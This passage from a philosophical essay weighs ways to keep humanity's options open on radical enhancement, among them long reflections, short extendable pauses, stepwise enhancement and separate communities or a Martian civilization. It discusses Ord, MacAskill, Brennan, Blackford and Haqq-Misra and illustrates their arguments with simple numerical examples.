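Ord could reply that security does not need to be perfect, and that some ways of achieving it are much easier to reverse than others. A treaty that limits dangerous weapons closes off fewer futures than a drug that makes everyone peaceful. A longer reflection also needs more security. A society with a 1% risk of catastrophe per century would have a 99% chance of completing a one-century reflection, but only a 37% chance of completing one that took 10,000 years. To have a 90% chance of completing the longer one, it would have to cut the risk to about 0.1% per century. So the objection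 is much stronger against proposals for the longest reflections, because they need the most drastic security measures.

### The control that a long halt needs

Hanson and Stocker also object to the control that a long reflection would require. A government can try to prevent a nuclear war by watching a limited number of weapons. Irreversible social change is harder to stop because it usually comes from millions of small decisions about where to live, what to buy and how to bring up children. If a society banned radical enhancement but let each generation become 1% more able than the last, average ability would rise by about half in 1,000 years and more than fiftyfold in 10,000. The society would have to forbid even these small gains to keep the question open for that long.

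The long reflection might also never end. After a few centuries, people would be used to a world in which nothing important changed, and many would think the world should stay that way. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever, and humanity would then forgo enhancement permanently without having decided to.

Ord wants only the few binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. This answers the charge of tyranny fairly well, but it means giving up on stopping gradual change. Viatopia avoids some of the difficulty because society can keep changing while people deliberate, but some options will disappear before they finish.

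A related paradox affects any attempt to keep options open. MacAskill wants a viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn, so that a dictator cannot abolish free debate. But institutions that nobody can overturn are locked in, and later generations may find a flaw in them. Slave-owners who had made their constitution permanent would have thought they were protecting something good. Expiry dates don't solve this, because a rule that every law must expire either expires as well or is permanent.

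Even given the paradox, some forms of lock-in are worse than others. A rule that protects people's ability to criticise and amend the other rules closes fewer options than a rule about what everyone must value. A society could make the first kind of rule difficult but not impossible to change, for instance by requiring two votes ten years apart, though a tyrant might still win both.

### Short pauses that grow

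The delays governments might accept are far shorter than those in Ord's plan. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI could pause frontier development for one month, which he thinks is much more feasible than the decades-long bans some people want. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they needed another, and later several more. He proposes the same method for a global convention, which would have one month to write a constitution and could adopt a temporary one for a year if it needed longer.

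If each extension were twice as long as the pause before it, a pause that began at one month would total more than a century after the tenth extension. But if each extension had a 90% chance of agreement, the chance of agreement on all ten would be only about 35%. A month or a year would also be far too short to see how enhanced people fared over a lifetime, though it might be long enough to design a trial.

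MacAskill calls this a positive version of the way leaders can turn a short hold on power into a permanent one. The resemblance is also a weakness, because leaders who extend a pause to think would make the same announcement as those who extend it because they like being in charge. Outsiders could tell them apart more easily if someone other than the leaders had to approve each extension.

### When later decision-makers are bad

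Waiting leaves a decision to future people whose character nobody can guarantee. Winston Oswald-Drummond makes this point about human extinction in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023). The option value argument holds that even if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good, we should keep civilization going, because our descendants can end it if it turns out badly. Oswald-Drummond replies that people in a truly terrible future would be unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to do that. If they could reflect and coordinate well enough to end it, their world would probably not be so terrible.

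Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz make a similar point in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, even though they favour reducing extinction risk. They think most of the expected future harm comes from worlds controlled by malicious or indifferent agents, who would make worse decisions than people could today. Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, observes that careful altruists who were willing to change course would already have averted most bad futures. He still gives option value some weight, partly because descendants will know more about the world.

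Magnus Vinding, in a comment on Oswald-Drummond's post, points out that option value comes with option *disvalue*, since an open future includes the option of doing something dreadful. In the earlier example, waiting for full information about enhancement was worth 4, on the assumption that the society would then decide sensibly. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a tyrant will take power during the wait and give everyone an enhancement that makes them docile, at a value of −30. Waiting is then worth:

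0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (−30) = 2.3

If the chance of a tyrant is above about 12%, waiting has negative expected value, and the society would do better to put enhancement permanently out of reach, if it could. A tyrant would ignore an ordinary ban, so the society would have to destroy the knowledge or build an enforcement system that no ruler could switch off. A tyrant who captured that system would be even harder to remove.

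MacAskill proposes making the tyrant less likely. *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing autocracy first among the ways to keep options open. He suggests training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. In the example, reducing the chance of a tyrant from 5% to 1% would raise the value of waiting from 2.3 to about 3.7. This seems better than giving up the option, though it does nothing about a society that decides freely but has bad values.

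Another commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post takes up that case. She says the argument for keeping options open works best when the person making it will also make the choice, and she doubts that humanity would choose as she would. Nobody would be reassured if machines that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips first held a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or if the pod people debated just as carefully how to convert the last few humans.

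## Small steps and societies that develop apart

A society that doubts its descendants will deliberate well can be careful in other ways. It could approach radical enhancement through many small changes, checking the result of each before allowing the next. Or it could let some communities change while others stay as they are. Unlike a long reflection without trials, both policies produce people who have experienced a new way of living.

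### Enhancement in stages

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, recommends small steps even though he would welcome a future of radically enhanced people. He calls radical enhancement "doubly unknown" because it would transform people and because nobody has been through it. Medical training transforms people too, but someone who wants to be a doctor has met doctors. Blackford compares the first radically enhanced people to a young American who travels around Europe hoping to find herself, though they would take a much greater risk. He concludes that moderate enhancement must come first, with pauses to take stock and decide whether to continue. He likens the work to building a medieval cathedral, which took generations.

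Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, develops a similar idea into a plan. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, so Brennan proposes repeating it. Once one set of moderate improvements has become normal, people can moderately improve on that, until their descendants have abilities that would seem radical today. He adds several conditions:

1. Each new enhancement must have only a moderate effect on a person, compared with her own baseline.
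2. Researchers measure that baseline when she is at least two years old.
3. She receives some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, so that later ones do not change her too much.
4. Each generation has a say in whether to continue, and can stop.
5. If the only enhancement available for the next stage is a radical one, society does not use it.

Suppose the aim is to raise average ability from 100 to 500, and each generation is 10% more able than the last. Reaching 500 would take 17 generations, or a little over 400 years. A child in the last generation would receive most of the enhancements before she was old enough to remember anything.

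Brennan argues that this plan avoids the losses Agar fears, because a toddler has only a rudimentary identity and no marriage or love of Jane Austen to lose. That is true, but the plan avoids those losses only by changing her before she has formed her values. Her parents make the large decision for her, as the parents of a deaf child do when they decide about an implant. Hardly anyone goes through the whole change as an adult, so hardly anyone can compare radically enhanced life with ordinary life from experience.

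### What people near a step can judge

People on either side of a small step can still understand each other. A woman whose memory improves by 10% remembers what it was like to forget names, and her husband can follow most of what she tells him about the difference. Her preferences will probably have shifted only a little, so her praise for the change is easier to interpret than a vampire's. Her neighbours can see how she is doing after twenty years. Brennan wants long intervals between stages so that scientists can look for unexpected effects before the next stage begins.

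A modest intervention can still be disturbing. Brennan discusses patients who receive deep brain stimulation through implanted electrodes for conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some come to feel unlike themselves and wonder whether a new trait is their own or comes from the device. He thinks people who want a mental change would adapt better than patients who only want relief from symptoms, but admits nobody has the data to confirm this.

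Small steps also reveal little about what lies further ahead. Suppose a society's present life is worth 50 by its own standard, and that life would be worth 60 at an ability of 150, 40 at 250, and 90 at 500. A society with a policy of stopping as soon as a step made life worse would never reach 500. If life at 500 were worth −50 instead, the policy would save it from disaster. People at 150 could not tell whether life at 500 would be worth 90 or −50, so the policy gives up some very good futures to avoid some terrible ones.

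The policy also depends on people being able to stop. Brennan thinks that waiting a generation between stages would keep society from coming to rely on enhancement. This seems optimistic, because a generation that grew up with better memories would design schools and jobs that required them, and 25 years is plenty of time to do that. It would then be hard to undo that stage, even if people could still refuse the next one.

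### A chain of acceptable steps

Each generation might accept a step as long as its children will still care about 90% of what it cares about. If every step removes a tenth of whatever remains of the first generation's values, only about 17% will be left after 17 steps. Every generation will have accepted its own step, even though the first would have refused to give up 83% at once.

Brennan considers a related objection, that humanity could lose its connection to its ancestors even if no individual lost her values. He asks how we would feel if our species had evolved from *Homo erectus* only 500 years ago. He thinks we would be more curious about *Homo erectus* than we are now, but would still look to our own species for our culture and philosophy. He therefore accepts that enhanced people might have little interest in us. He replies that they would have become this way by repeatedly trying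 to improve humanity, and that any generation could stop if the changes were making people worse off.

This reply does not specify whose standard would determine whether people were worse off. Each generation would judge by values that earlier steps had already changed. The seventeenth generation could review its situation honestly and find nothing wrong, even if almost everything the first generation loved had disappeared.

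The objection therefore comes from the first generation, since the last is content and those in between approved the steps they took. The first generation will be dead before the chain reaches its end, but when they decide about the first step, they can count the rest of the chain as one of its risks. Suppose that, by their values, the first step is worth 5 and the end of the chain is worth −60. They should refuse if the first step raises the probability of that end by more than about eight percentage points. If their descendants would probably start the chain anyway, refusing achieves little. If the first step would create an industry with a strong interest in selling the second, refusing may be right even though the first step is good in itself.

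The objection has less force as a limit on what later generations may choose. Blackford points out that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many old justifications for war. People today live at the end of a chain of changes that someone in the past would have refused. Their approval of those changes, like the vampires' approval of the bite, does not prove that the changes were good.

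The first generation has much less to complain about if, at each step, parents who opposed the change were later persuaded by reasons they could understand than if their children simply grew up used to it. To help people tell which happened, the first generation could leave a document, like the one the volunteers in a trial could write, for every later review to consult. In the example, more than half of the original values would be gone by the seventh step. Requiring the seventh generation to respond publicly to the document before going on would be better than stopping the process there, which would give dead people a veto.

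Brennan also discusses the difficulty of saying when enhancement becomes radical, since no single step makes the difference, just as no single grain of sand makes a heap. He suggests four warning signs:

- an ability that no unenhanced human could have
- serious debate about whether enhanced people have a higher moral status
- a large change in how vulnerable people are, physically or mentally
- enhanced and unenhanced people no longer being able to relate to each other

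These are only indications. Brennan gives the record for a vertical jump as 5.4 feet, so jumping ten feet straight up would be beyond any unenhanced human, but he doesn't think that ability would be particularly radical. This vagueness does not defeat the first generation's objection, because that generation can reject the end of the chain without knowing exactly where it should have stopped.

### A world that explores

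Brennan's plan would take most of a society in the same direction, though he expects some groups to refuse, much as the Amish avoid a lot of modern technology. He thinks it would be unreasonable to wait until everyone agreed, and notes that there was never a global vote on the internet. Blackford recounts a 1929 prediction by the scientist J. D. Bernal that humanity would split, with one part perfecting ordinary human life and the other trying uncertainly to move beyond it.

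In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treats diversity as worth protecting. He hopes for a morally exploratory world, in which people can try different values and ways of organizing society and learn from the results. One reason is that people tend to approve of whichever values won. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now celebrate the outcome as moral progress.

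MacAskill thinks free speech would help better ideas to spread. He also favours fairly free migration, which would let people "vote with their feet" by leaving unattractive societies, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports. His most unusual suggestion is to test different social systems in charter cities, which have their own laws and could be Marxist, environmentalist or anarchist. His precedent is Shenzhen, where China introduced more liberal economic policies in 1979 and average income rose two hundredfold over forty years. A Happier World's *What is value lock-in* adds that the experiment inspired reforms across the country.

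Matt Johnson, in Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022), objects to using inhabited cities as laboratories. He thinks political scientists can learn what works by studying existing societies and history, and that Marxism doesn't need another trial. He attributes Shenzhen's growth to market reforms that had already worked elsewhere in Asia. His argument is strong for economic policy, but there is no history of radically enhanced societies to study.

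Johnson's worry about the inhabitants is more serious for enhancement. A citizen who disliked an anarchist city could move away, but moving would not undo an irreversible enhancement. The results would also be harder to judge, because economists could not measure the value of living an enhanced life the way they measured incomes in Shenzhen.

Exploration could also leave too little room for people who want no part in it. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes MacAskill's hope that "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values will guide the future. Schliesser replies that preserving many values is different from tolerating people who are closed-minded or unwilling to take moral risks. He cites the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argues that people's basic interest is in not being forced into ends they find repugnant, rather than in choosing their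 ends. On that view, protecting a village that refuses every experiment should take priority over the number of experiments in a morally exploratory world. The village would also be useful to the explorers, who would need an unchanged way of life to compare with their own.

### A second civilization on Mars

A settlement on another planet would be harder to absorb than a charter city. Haqq-Misra (2014), in *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars*, proposes letting Mars develop as an independent civilization. He believes humanity already has the technical knowledge to deal with problems such as climate change but lacks the moral insight to use it. Transformative experiences can provide new insight by making people re-examine their preferences. In one of his examples, a rich young man goes on a canoe trip with friends and finds more joy in nature than in anything he owns. Haqq-Misra hopes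 that a new civilization could have a similar effect on humanity, on these terms:

1. Permanent settlers give up their citizenship on Earth and become Martians. They cannot represent any group on Earth or acquire wealth there.
2. Governments, companies and individuals on Earth cannot trade with Mars or interfere in its development.
3. Scientific exploration can continue if it does not interfere with Martian civilization. The planets share research and information only for scientific or educational purposes.
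4. Only Martians decide how to use land on Mars, and nobody from Earth can own any.
5. Anything that people bring to Mars becomes part of its civilization, and Earth cannot demand Martian resources.

Under Haqq-Misra's proposal, if a SpaceX crew reached Mars first, the company would immediately lose control over the crew. If a Chinese crew followed, the two crews would have to settle any land dispute themselves. People on Earth could send gifts but could not ask for anything in return. Haqq-Misra wants people to agree to these terms before anyone lands, because he thinks Earth's interests would be very hard to remove once established.

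The terms would allow Martians to develop values that nobody on Earth shares, but those values might not be better. Haqq-Misra concedes that people can't easily tell in advance which transformative experiences will be harmful. One extra civilization also wouldn't make a very informative experiment. If Martians turned out to be unusually cooperative, the cause might be their institutions, the kind of person who volunteers for Mars, or the danger of quarrelling where everyone shares an air supply.

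The terms also apply to people who chose to leave Earth, and do not mention those born on Mars, who would not have chosen to take part in the experiment. Even the settlers might be less independent than the terms suggest, because a colony that needed spare parts from Earth would have good reason to please whoever sent them, although the sender could not demand payment.

In *Sovereignty on Mars*, Haqq-Misra (2025) calls the model "admittedly idealistic" and doubts that anyone will adopt it. He expects spacefaring countries to resist new treaties, a world space agency and any compulsory sharing of resources. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country can claim territory on Mars, but equipment landed there still belongs to its original owner, who would have to agree to give it up.

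### When separation preserves choice

Whether the changed people live on Mars or in the next valley, separation keeps both ways of life available only if it meets four conditions:

- The unchanged society survives.
- Its members can go on refusing the change.
- The changed people do not dominate it.
- Reports can cross the gap between them.

Free migration lets people choose between societies, but if those who leave to be enhanced cannot change back, the unchanged society can disappear without anyone attacking it. If a tenth of each generation leaves, the society will have only about 12% of its original population after twenty generations. To avoid shrinking, each generation would have to be about 11% larger than the last before anyone left.

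Refusing to change can also become worse than changing as more people change. In the earlier example of a thousand adults, six hundred were curious about enhancement and four hundred were not. Suppose that, by the reluctant members' present values, ordinary life is worth 50 if nobody changes, and enhanced life is worth 40. For every tenth of the population that changes, ordinary life loses 2, because employers and schools begin to expect enhanced abilities. Once the six hundred have changed, ordinary life is worth only 38, so the other four hundred change as well. Nobody has forced them, but they end up with a life worth 40 instead of 50.

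A separate society could protect the four hundred if the pressure did not cross the border. Haqq-Misra's ban on trade would help, because ordinary workers would not have to compete with enhanced ones, though the ordinary society would have to do without its neighbour's cheaper medicines and better machines. The ban would not help if the neighbour built a stronger army.

Changing late could be harder than changing early. Under Brennan's plan, people whose families had refused every earlier stage could catch up by undergoing radical enhancement in one step. He would require a health assessment and fully informed consent, as some places do for voluntary euthanasia, and he describes the choice as a decision to "psychologically euthanise" oneself. After 17 generations of refusal, descendants would therefore have to either stay behind at a growing disadvantage or give up their present selves in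 the kind of sudden change that small steps were supposed to avoid.

Diversity of thought has ended in conquest before. A Happier World recounts how Confucians, Legalists and Mohists competed in China during a long period of war. In 221 BC the state of Qin, influenced by Legalism, completed its conquest of the country and suppressed the other schools. Its dynasty lasted only 15 years. Confucianism then became dominant, and later dynasties embraced it until 1912. Enhanced people might economically outgrow ordinary people without needing to conquer them. If the two groups' economies started at the same size, and the enhanced economy grew by 3% a year while the ordinary one grew by 1%, the enhanced economy would be about seven times as large as the other after a century.

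They might also stop caring about their neighbours. Blackford warns that if humans and posthumans did not feel the spontaneous empathy that people now feel for each other, cooperation could break down, leading to civil strife. Brennan discusses Agar's fear that enhanced people would claim a higher moral status and treat ordinary people as people now treat animals, such as by using them in medical experiments. Brennan replies that the two groups would differ by only one moderate step, but this would not reassure those who had refused every step.

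Schliesser argues that anyone who values lasting cultural diversity should think about the institutions that prevent empire, and that MacAskill neglects them. In the case of enhancement, a society would need to build these institutions before one side became much stronger, because after that the rules would hold only as long as the stronger side chose to follow them.

Even peaceful neighbours may stop understanding each other. Enhanced people could develop a language for thoughts that ordinary humans cannot have, a possibility Brennan takes from Bostrom. They could still report that they were healthy and that few regretted the change, but ordinary people could not tell what made their lives good. An enhanced historian, in turn, might know every fact about ordinary marriage and still struggle to see its point, just as people now struggle to see the point of a bird's display.

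More contact would improve the reports but increase the pressure to change. Haqq-Misra tries to separate these effects with terms that ban trade but allow scientific and educational exchange. That is a sensible compromise, though ordinary people might learn more about Martian life from casual conversation and personal letters than from research papers.

Combining small steps with diversity could help with the gap. If some people stayed behind at each stage, there might eventually be communities with average abilities of 100, 150, 225, 340 and 500. Each could talk to its neighbours and pass reports from the most enhanced down the line. If each of the four retellings kept 90% of the meaning, about 66% would reach the ordinary community, although the missing third might contain whatever made the new life worth living. Each community would also have to survive and resist pressure from more enhanced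 ones. If the one at 225 died out, the people at 150 would have to interpret reports from 340 directly.
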